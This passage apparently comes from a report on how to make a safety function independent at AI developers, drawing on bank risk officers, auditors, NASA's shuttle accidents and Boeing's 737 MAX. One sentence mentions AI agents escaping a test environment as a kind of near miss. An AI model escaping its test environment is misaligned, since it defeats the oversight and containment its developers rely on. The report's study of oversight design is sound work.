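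It's not clear how the stronger companies avoided losses. Ellul and Yerramilli initially found that these companies bought fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link disappeared once they accounted for the very largest companies holding a disproportionate share of those securities.

They also split the index into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active committee, and higher profits mainly with a well-paid risk officer. But when they compared each company with itself over time, neither part was significantly linked to tail risk on its own.

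### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

These are correlations, with the same weakness as Keys and colleagues' finding about risk managers' pay. A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and lend carefully. Banks that plan to take big risks might also hire strong officers to manage those risks, which would make the officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, which makes the worry about cautious banks more serious.

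They had two main ways of separating the effect of risk management from that of a company's own caution. First, they compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. The full index was still linked to tail risk. Second, they predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The predicted score was also linked to tail risk, which is better evidence of cause because a company's own caution shouldn't affect what its peers did.

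The second method assumes that peers' reforms have no other connection with a company's later risk. That's debatable, because a 1999 law let banks enter new lines of business, and companies of similar size may have responded in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk managers restrain risk, and that changing attitudes affect both the strength of risk managers and the level of risk. They say it's very difficult to separate these two explanations.

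### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

For *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected basic information on 372 American banks and details of reporting lines for 85 of them, mostly larger ones. The shares of those 85 banks lost an average of 26 percent between July 2007 and December 2008.

The table shows their main estimates, adjusted for factors such as size, capital and types of business. Return on equity here means two years of profit as a share of the book value of shareholders' equity in 2006.

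| Chief risk officer in 2006 | Banks | Share return | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the board | 7 | 24 points higher | 10 points higher |
| Reported to the chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |
| All other banks | 72 | Baseline | Baseline |

The gap in share returns between the first two groups is 52 percentage points, which seems far too large to be due to reporting lines alone. It is also based on only 13 banks. If one of the seven banks in the first group had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have been 10 points lower.

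Aebi and colleagues used data from 2006, before the crisis, so the crisis couldn't have caused the reporting lines. But cautious banks might both choose certain reporting lines and perform better in a crisis, and they say no valid statistical instrument exists to address this. As a partial check, they adjusted for how each bank had performed in the 1998 crisis, and the results held. Comparing each bank before and after it changed its reporting line would be a stronger test, but a single year of data doesn't allow it. One of the three authors worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he knew the job well but may have been sympathetic to the people who do it.

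Other signs of a strong risk function were less clearly linked with better performance. Having the risk officer on the executive board had no significant link with returns, and all six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on that board. On the study's estimates, banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met at least six or seven times a year. The average committee met about four times.

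Aebi and colleagues suspect that an independent risk officer lowers returns in good years, when shareholders want more risk. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that, in normal years, a stronger risk function was linked to higher profits and had no link with share returns.

### What happened when the law required a chief risk officer?

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, forced some banks to change. This allowed a better test of cause and effect, because those banks hadn't chosen the change.

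The Federal Reserve adopted Regulation YY in 2014 to carry out parts of the Act. It requires the chief risk officer of a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer oversees the company's risk limits and must report emerging risks to the committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with objective judgement.

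This gives the risk officer two solid reporting lines, so she can't lawfully report only to the chief executive. But the rule doesn't specify which boss prevails if they disagree, and it doesn't give her a veto over a loan or a trade. In the same year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, adopted guidelines for large national banks that went further. The board or its risk committee had to approve the risk officer's appointment, removal and pay, and no executive in charge of a front-line business could oversee the risk staff. A similar rule for AI developers would have stopped OpenAI from putting safety under a vice president of research, if the rule treated research as front-line work.

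*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, tested whether risk changed at banks that had to appoint a risk officer or create a risk committee because of the Dodd-Frank Act. It compared these banks with others that already had both, and banks just above the original $10 billion threshold for a committee with banks just below it. Their 2023 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, reports the results of 120 versions of the analysis, using data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the versions, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the rest.

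They concluded that the requirement had no effect on risk. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that banks became less risky after the Act passed, but the new committees and officers didn't seem to be the reason.

This is the best evidence on cause from the bank studies, and it should lower confidence in the earlier studies. One explanation for the difference is that a bank that appoints a risk officer only because it must can pick a weak one and ignore her. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also suggest that some banks may have felt safer with a risk officer and so taken more risk.

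However, the study doesn't show whether the reporting line matters. Banks that already had a risk officer had to follow the same reporting rule as those that didn't, so comparing the two groups can't reveal that rule's effect. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. The null result therefore applies most clearly to risk committees, less clearly to having a risk officer, and least clearly to having that officer report to the board.

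### Auditors who reported to the board

Under the IIA's model, a chief auditor reports functionally to the board's audit committee but may report administratively to the chief financial officer, which is awkward because she audits much of his work.

In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed bank lending officers. They thought that internal audit departments reporting to senior management offered less protection against fraudulent accounts than those reporting only to the audit committee. The survey measured lenders' perceptions, not how much fraud either kind of department catches.

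Chief auditors do come under pressure. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) describes a survey of 494 of them in North America. More than half said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49 percent had been told to stay away from high-risk areas. Some were warned that they would lose their jobs, and others had their budgets cut.

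In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, found that auditors reported less fraud risk to the board's audit committee than to management. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk of fraud to the committee, and those who felt threatened lowered their assessments.

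This has at least two possible explanations. The chief auditor may be wary of displeasing the audit committee as another boss with the power to appoint and dismiss her. Or reporting a problem to the committee may seem like accusing the managers she works with every day, whereas telling the managers lets them fix it quietly. Calder's safety head would face both concerns on the Wednesday before a launch. She might tell the head of research frankly that the cyber tests are inadequate, then tell the committee that they are "still in progress".

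The experiment shows that a line to the board doesn't guarantee an honest report, but it doesn't show that companies should keep auditors away from the board. An auditor who is frank with a manager achieves little if the manager is committing the fraud. Auditors in an experiment also can't lose their jobs, and auditors who deal with a committee every month may find it less intimidating.

Committee members can also resist bad news. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) reports evidence that audit committee members judged an allegation less credible if it threatened their own reputations, and used that judgment to justify not investigating. A director who approved one of Calder's models might react the same way to a report that the model's safeguards never worked.

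A good relationship with the audit committee may not make internal auditors more willing to report problems. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) reports an Australian experiment in which the relationship made no difference. Auditors' involvement in running the company's risk management affected their willingness, which supports the IIA's view that auditors should stay out of management's decisions.

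The effect of a reporting line may also depend on whether auditors expect to move into management. In an experiment with 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry, the reporting line made no significant difference to risk assessments when audit was a career in itself. When the company used its audit department to train future managers, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted. Another experiment found no significant difference between career auditors and future managers, so the question is far from settled. If the first result is right, having Calder's safety head report to the board would matter most if her staff hoped to move into product roles.

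### HBOS and its head of regulatory risk

HBOS, a large British bank, nearly collapsed in 2008 and had to be rescued by a competitor and the government. Paul Moore had been its head of regulatory risk, responsible for checking that it followed the financial regulator's rules. In 2009 he told a parliamentary committee he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, removed Moore in 2004. According to Moore, his replacement came from sales and had never worked in risk management.

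Crosby denied dismissing Moore for raising concerns, and the bank described the change as part of a reorganization. The accounting firm KPMG investigated for HBOS and rejected Moore's allegations, but it was also the bank's auditor and had that relationship to protect. After Moore's evidence became public, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the regulator.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the bank's central risk staff had little standing compared with the divisions that made the loans, and that several risk directors lacked expertise in risk management. The Commission blamed this on how the bank had set up its risk function.

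By his own account, Moore could speak to the HBOS board, but the chief executive still removed him. His case is weaker evidence for the common claim that HBOS would have survived if the board had listened to him, because his job mostly concerned rules on selling to customers, while the bank's worst losses came from corporate lending.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few companies' shares, failed to pay what it owed. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's board and published its report that July. It found no fraud by the bank's staff but blamed a failure of management and controls in the investment bank, especially in the business that served hedge funds and similar clients.

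The business had its own risk team. When that team's head died, the business replaced him with a colleague who had spent years managing its relationship with Archegos and keeping that client happy. The new head then had to judge the client's risk. The head of product could make a similar appointment under Calder's first chart.

Credit Suisse also had a separate credit risk department outside the business. Its staff saw that Archegos had gone far over its limits and wanted the client to put up more money as security. The business agreed to ask but let the discussions drag on for months, and the risk staff didn't insist on a decision or warn top executives in time. Meanwhile, the bank kept returning money to Archegos under the old terms.

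So the risk staff had an independent reporting line, but it wasn't enough. They also needed a deadline after which the bank would stop trading with Archegos if Archegos hadn't paid. Without one, the business side could get its way by stalling, as it could under a default-launch rule. The report also said the risk function had lost experienced people, and more senior staff might have been harder to stall.

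### What carries over to AI?

These numbers won't apply to AI developers. Researchers can use a bank's share price to measure its risk every trading day, and Ellul and Yerramilli followed 72 companies for up to 16 years. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the disasters they most need to prevent have never happened.

Suppose a direct line to the board halves a developer's chance of a serious accident, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years of data from developers with a direct line and as many from developers without one. With three developers in each group, collecting that much data would take about 770 years. Researchers could count near misses instead, such as agents escaping from a test environment, but a developer with better monitoring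 would record more of them, so the safer company might look worse.

Aebi and colleagues judged banks by their share prices, which are also a poorer guide for AI developers because people outside the company may suffer most of the harm from a bad release.

A bank's risk officer can often reduce a position by a tenth or lower a limit, which makes her job easier in one respect. Calder can start with a small release, but its safety head will more often have to oppose the whole launch. That objection is more visible and costs the company more, so the personal threat felt by the auditors in Norman and colleagues' study may be stronger for the safety head.

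The Dodd-Frank result suggests that developers may not make their models safer by naming an executive to monitor risk only because the European Commission's code expects one. The bank studies give somewhat better support for an experienced board committee that meets often, although a developer might need more meetings than a bank. If Calder released a model every month, a committee that met six times a year would miss half of its launches.

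## What did NASA and Boeing learn about separating safety from schedule?

NASA lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts, in 1986 and 2003. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators questioned witnesses under oath and read internal messages, so their findings show who objected, and to whom, in much more detail than the bank studies do. But the investigators knew the outcomes, which can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time.

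### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings that cold weather had stiffened. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the events of the previous evening.

NASA passed launch decisions up through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers at NASA's centers, who answered to a program manager in Houston, and a senior official at headquarters chaired the final review. The engineers who were worried about the O-rings worked at the bottom level, for Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

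On the first call that evening, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall center, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he suggested telling the program manager. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the project office, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he decided not to pass the concern up.

On a second call, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching if the O-rings would be colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. George Hardy of Marshall said the advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

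Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launch.

Hardy's remark suggests that Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, and its managers gave it up. Their company depended on NASA for its booster contract, and they had accepted a reversed burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The written rule was still to hold the launch unless readiness was shown, but the people on the call treated launching as the default.

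Marshall's managers had good reason to doubt Thiokol's exact limit of 53°F. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so temperature didn't fully explain the problem, and Boisjoly admitted that he had no data to quantify his concern. But these were poor reasons to fly in weather nobody had tested.

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the call before the Challenger launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the head of quality at Marshall reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

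Making safety staff independent might not have been enough to prevent the Challenger accident, though. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project managers to report most safety problems to the program manager. The director of safety in Houston had submitted that change himself, and later said he was trying to streamline the system.

### Columbia's last flight

The commission wanted a safety office that reported to NASA's administrator, had direct authority across the agency, and had enough staff of its own. NASA created an office within months, but its head didn't get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on funding from the programs they checked. Government auditors criticized this in 1990. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA still hadn't fixed it.

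In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on video the next day and wanted military photographs of the wing. Shuttle managers cancelled one request because it hadn't gone through proper channels. They asked the team studying the strike to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the photographs, without explaining how. But the team needed the photographs to find out whether the wing was damaged.

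The team had to rely on a computer model instead, for debris about 400 times larger than the model was designed to handle. The team's 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the senior managers' meeting. Linda Ham, who chaired that meeting, was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, and the board found that her priority was to avoid delaying it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

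| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern? | Engineers at a contractor | Engineers at several NASA centers and contractors |
| What did they ask for? | A launch delay | Photographs of the wing |
| Who turned them down? | Their own managers, after NASA objected | Shuttle program managers |
| What did they have to prove? | That the seals would fail | That the foam had endangered the crew |
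| Where were the safety staff? | Not invited | In the meetings, mostly silent |

By 2003, NASA had corrected one fault by having safety staff attend the meetings. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the staff listened and agreed.

The board's explanation starts with shuttle managers paying the people who checked their work. The managers bought safety services from NASA's centers and decided how much to buy. Safety careers had also lost prestige. One official in Houston held four roles across his center, the shuttle program and headquarters. Before each launch, he organized a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered his own work.

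Safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analysis. They could either approve what the engineers had written or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority but very little real authority.

### The board's two remedies

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended taking two kinds of decision away from the shuttle program. The first kind, technical decisions, would go to an independent technical authority, a group of engineers responsible for the technical standards. Only they could grant waivers (permission to fly without meeting a standard). They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze trends and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

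Before Challenger, NASA had put a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without the officials above him knowing. Warwick's article in Flight International quotes Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The second remedy gave the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct line authority over everyone in the shuttle program's safety organization. The program could no longer appraise its safety staff or decide how many of them to fund.

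The board based this advice partly on organizations with better records. The US Navy's reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets, and those launches had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Air Force may have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, and a naval reactor is a different kind of machine from a shuttle.

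The Navy's reactor program also made the engineers who set the technical requirements responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office of inspectors. At NASA, the board found that system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little power to influence the shuttle's design. So the board wanted safety to be independent of budgets and launch dates but close to the engineering. That's harder to arrange than a separate department, because the best engineers usually work for the program.

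### What NASA built

In 2003, NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests on any program's problems. It then appointed senior engineers as "warrant holders", who answered to the agency's chief engineer for technical standards and waivers. In 2006, it replaced the warrants with a system run through its centers' engineering departments, alongside separate authorities for safety and for crew health. This brought the technical authority closer to the people doing the work, but it also placed that authority in centers that depended on the big programs for much of their business.

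BTW Media reports that an independent task group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted carried out before the next flight. Seven of the group's members added a separate statement sharply criticizing NASA's leadership. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, and NASA suspended shuttle flights again.

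The clearest test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the next shuttle launch "no-go" because they thought foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor put their dissent in writing but didn't appeal, because they also thought the crew could take refuge on the station. The shuttle flew safely in July.

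By this report's definition, they didn't have a veto. But the new system worked much better than the old one. The objection reached Griffin, NASA's administrator, in plain words, and he gave reasons for overriding it and took responsibility. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, since most flights with a serious flaw also land safely.

In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had malfunctioned. Boeing thought the capsule was safe, but NASA brought it back empty, and its administrator cited the shuttle accidents as a reason for caution. The decision was costly and embarrassing, so it is decent evidence that NASA had changed. However, an investigation NASA published in February 2026 blamed poor leadership and decision-making as well as faulty hardware.

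### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The Boeing employees who needed protection worked partly for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes a unit inside the company to do much of the work. Engineers in that unit are employed and paid by Boeing, but they examine designs, decide whether they meet the rules and sign off on the FAA's behalf.

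The FAA used to individually appoint the company engineers who check aircraft on its behalf, and it dealt with them directly. Under the current system, which Boeing joined in 2009, company managers select and supervise these engineers, subject to FAA oversight. An engineer who finds a fault late in the process may therefore have to delay her own employer's aircraft.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 members of the unit, and 35 percent described pressure or similar problems. That's only about 11 people, but the interviews took place two years after the second crash, when Boeing had good reason to be careful.

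The House committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot concluded that the result could have been catastrophic. The same software later pushed the nose down in both crashes. Several of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. It's not clear that pressure kept them quiet. They may have thought the result was unusual, because Boeing assumed pilots would react within about four seconds.

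### Moving the engineers

Boeing's engineers had reported mainly to the business leader of their aircraft program and secondarily to the company's chief engineer. In September 2019, a committee of Boeing's board recommended that they report mainly to the chief engineer and secondarily to the business leader, and Boeing adopted the change. Boeing also created a safety organization that reported to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board. This organization supervised the engineers who certified aircraft for the FAA.

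Boeing's chief engineer was still a company executive, but he wasn't responsible for delivering a particular aircraft on time. In 2026, OpenAI instead put safety under an executive who also had to deliver research.

An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the certifying engineers or retaliate against them. Boeing had changed the engineers' reporting line, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that determined whom the company would furlough first. The panel also found that some employees doubted they could report problems without reprisal, and that senior managers' beliefs about Boeing's safety culture differed from what other staff experienced.

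Schedule pressure on Boeing's certification staff may have continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of violations. It alleged that an employee outside the certification unit had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. An independent reporting line wouldn't have prevented the request, because the two weren't in the same unit, but it might have made the request easier to refuse.

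Changing the reporting lines of Boeing's design engineers did little to address the causes of a different failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed four bolts at the factory and nobody had put them back. Federal investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

### What distance costs

Separation can give safety staff more authority but less input into the design. The 2024 panel found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors (the study of how people use equipment) and to pilots' views when it designed aircraft. Human factors specialists and pilots, like safety researchers at an AI developer, have the most influence while the design can still change.

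NASA's 2006 arrangement is one compromise between independence and early involvement. The technical experts stay in engineering departments and work on the program every day, while someone outside the program controls their careers and funding. They still depend on colleagues for information, and after a few years they may come to see problems the way the program does.

### Would a new chart have saved either shuttle?

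The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a rival explanation of the accidents. In her 1996 book on Challenger, she argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept damage that the original design didn't allow, rather than knowingly breaking the rules to meet a deadline. She called this process the normalization of deviance. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes her work as a landmark.

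Hot gas was never supposed to damage the shuttle's O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. Similar damage then looked normal, and slightly worse damage became acceptable too. NASA likewise came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier strikes. Spaceflight Now reports that Vaughan called this an "incremental descent into poor judgment".

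Safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If foam destroyed an average of one shuttle flight in 100, NASA would still have had a 42 percent chance of flying 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle, which is how many it flew between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

On Vaughan's account, an independent safety officer could have made the same mistake, because the officer would have read the same reassuring flight history. Boisjoly's testimony is good evidence for this. Even he, who fought hardest to stop the launch, had been comfortable flying with damaged O-rings in normal weather. He objected when the cold went beyond past experience.

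Reporting lines still matter under Vaughan's explanation. According to PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), she also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among separate groups that tended to keep it to themselves. That depends partly on who reports to whom. And on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers had recognized the danger, so gradual acceptance of it can't fully explain why their managers overruled them. Vaughan told the Columbia board that problems will recur unless an organization changes the parts of its system that produced them.

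The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted much of her analysis and still recommended a new structure. Its proposed technical authority was supposed to counter the gradual acceptance of problems by tracking trends and by deciding what counted as an anomaly, instead of leaving that to the people who wanted to fly. If Calder copied this, someone outside research would compare each model with the limits the company set at the beginning, instead of with the last model it released without an accident. That person could still grow used to small breaches, but would have to approve each one as a waiver, and Calder's board could count the waivers.

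## Which designs keep a veto independent, and what do they cost?

Executives who can't overrule a safety head can still replace her, cut her budget or launch before she has finished testing. Blocking only one of these tactics leaves them the others. Banks, drug makers, nuclear suppliers and auditors have rules against most of these tactics, and since 2022 several researchers have adapted those rules for AI developers.

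### Appointment, pay and budget

A safety head with a functional reporting line to a board committee takes her mandate from the directors and sends her findings straight to them, so the chief executive can't soften what they read. The Federal Reserve requires a direct line like this for chief risk officers at large American banks. A chief executive can still influence the committee by sitting in on every meeting or briefing the members first. A monthly meeting without executives would make that harder, and would take a few hours of the directors' time. The direct line may also make the safety head less frank, since internal auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment reported lower levels of risk when they reported to the board than when they reported to management.

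The reporting line does little to protect the safety head's independence if an executive still decides her bonus. The committee therefore also needs to appoint her, set her pay and hold the only power to dismiss her, as American guidelines already require for risk officers at large national banks. This stops the head of product from replacing her with someone less likely to object. He can still ask for a reorganization that moves half her staff into research, so the committee should also have to approve changes to her mandate and staffing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest testing outside supervisors by asking who can fire them and who pays their pensions, and these questions work just as well for a safety head. The drawback of committee control is that directors who see her for a few hours a month may misjudge her performance, and may keep a poor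 safety head for too long.

A protected budget covers money, staff and computing time that management can't cut or delay. A company may not deliver the budget it promises. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. Testers also need priority as well as a quota, because an executive could give them the agreed amount of computing time in the wrong weeks. Suppose Calder reserves 3 percent of its computers for testing and the testers need them for 20 weeks a year. If the machines sit idle for the other 32 weeks, Calder wastes about 1.8 percent of its capacity. It could avoid most of this waste by lending the machines to research, provided that the testers can take them back within a day.

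### Rules for the deadline

Default-hold puts the burden of proof on the people who want the launch. Nuclear suppliers work under a version of it. The quality standard NQA-1, as reproduced by EFCOG, a group of American nuclear contractors, requires quality staff to make sure that further "processing, delivery, installation, or use is controlled" until someone has properly dealt with a defect. An AI developer could easily evade the rule by calling a release a preview or a small trial, so product managers shouldn't decide what counts as a release. The drawback is delay, including needless delay if the reviewer is ill or slow. Calder could limit this by appointing a deputy and setting a deadline. If the safety head gives no written reason for the hold within 14 days, the decision could go to the committee while the release stays on hold.

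A release can also require two signatures, one from the executive who owns the risk and one from the safety head. Many banks do this for large loans. It stops either person from approving a release alone, but how many more flaws it catches depends on how independently they work. If each would miss 20 percent of serious flaws, two independent checks would together miss only 4 percent, but they would still miss about 20 percent if the safety head relied on the executive's summary. Each may also sign assuming that the other has checked.

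Clear rules do not by themselves make a veto independent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75 percent for its go/no-go protocols, even though they leave the decision to the chief executive or a designee.

Under a written override, an executive who overrules a safety warning must send the board written reasons within a fixed time, ideally before the launch, and so can't claim afterwards that nobody raised the problem. NASA had something similar in 2006, when its administrator overruled two written objections to a shuttle flight and gave his reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the name of anyone who overrides a warning but keeping the objectors' names confidential, so that junior staff can object safely. They warn that a company may log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change the outcome.

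An executive can also keep the register empty by persuading the objector to withdraw. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers withdrew their advice against launching, so a register of overrides would have had no entry. The register therefore needs to include both the first recommendation and the last. Executives may write less candidly in a document that a court could later demand, which is a drawback because the board needs to know what they thought.

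### A route for dissent

If the safety head has stopped objecting, a protected reporting route lets a tester take concerns directly to a director or the internal auditor without fear of punishment. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous channel, and to pass reports to the directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting can help directors address a recurring problem, but it is too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

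*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a faster design for a hypothetical state-backed project. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a power to the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

If each of 200 employees wrongly stopped a project once in five years, there would be 40 false halts a year. At two hours each, Calder would lose a little over three days a year. That is a small loss as long as someone can end a false halt quickly. Protecting the employee who stopped the project is harder. A manager can find another reason to dismiss her, and anonymity gives her little protection if only three people ran the test she is complaining about.

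### Drug batches, reactors and personal data

Three existing laws protect a checker inside a company, each in a different way.

| | Drug quality unit (US) | Nuclear quality staff (US) | Data protection officer (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the product | Approves or rejects every batch | Finds problems and verifies the solutions | Advises and monitors |
| Independence | The section sets no reporting line | Enough freedom from cost and schedule | No instructions, reports to top management |
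| Protection from punishment | None in the section | In a separate rule | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
| Resources | Adequate laboratories | Enough authority and organizational freedom | Whatever the tasks require |

American drug makers must have a quality control unit that can reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects the specifications that affect a drug's purity and strength, under *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (section 211.22 of the federal rules, on eCFR). Calder could copy the power over specifications by letting its safety head approve the pass mark for a test before anyone sees the results. But the section doesn't specify whom the unit reports to, so a factory manager could use the salary of the unit's head to discourage the unit from using its legal powers.

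The drug model fits AI poorly because a drug batch has a specification. The maker has written down how much active ingredient each tablet may contain, and the wider drug rules in eCFR require laboratory tests against the final specifications before release. A tablet with half the labelled dose clearly fails. Calder's testers, by contrast, might spend 30 hours failing to get a model to help with a cyberattack and not know whether they would succeed in 60. Calder might also lose its main product for the year by rejecting a model, whereas a drug company that rejects a batch loses only that batch.

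Appendix B of the US nuclear reactor rules, as quoted in training slides from the regulator, NRC (2009), requires quality staff to report at a high enough level to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The word "sufficient" is open to wide interpretation. A company could put its quality staff under a vice president who doesn't run the project but earns a bonus when it finishes on time.

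Nuclear quality staff mostly check that construction matches an approved design. Engineers and the regulator have already debated whether that design is safe. An AI model has no equivalent design because its abilities emerge from training, so an AI reviewer has to judge both the standard and the product at the same time.

The nuclear approach is also expensive. NEI (2025), the industry's trade association, attributes a shortage of qualified suppliers partly to plant closures and the cost of maintaining certified quality programs. NEI has an interest in lighter rules, but the effect is plausible. A small AI developer might struggle to pay for a separate safety team, and if only the largest companies could afford one, a rule requiring one would also protect them from competition.

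EU law gives the data protection officer unusual job security. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Position of the data protection officer*, bars anyone from instructing the officer on how to do the job or punishing the officer for doing it. It also requires a company to involve the officer in good time in everything that concerns personal data. However, the officer can't stop a product. The officer reports to "the highest management level", which may be the chief executive who wants to launch the product, and a company can still dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason.

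The law also bars conflicts of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may have a conflict if a second job involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. A similar rule for AI would probably bar anyone who decides how to train a model from being its independent reviewer. OpenAI's combined post of vice president of research and safety looks hard to reconcile with such a rule. The comparison is limited because data protection officers apply a detailed law and can consult a regulator, whereas no statute sets an acceptable level of danger for most severe AI risks.

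### Schuett's three lines, and later proposals

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who now publishes as Jonas Freund, describes how an AI company could use the three lines model. The second line would be lawyers, compliance staff and a risk team led by a chief risk officer, who would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. It would support and challenge researchers, which is a weaker power than a veto.

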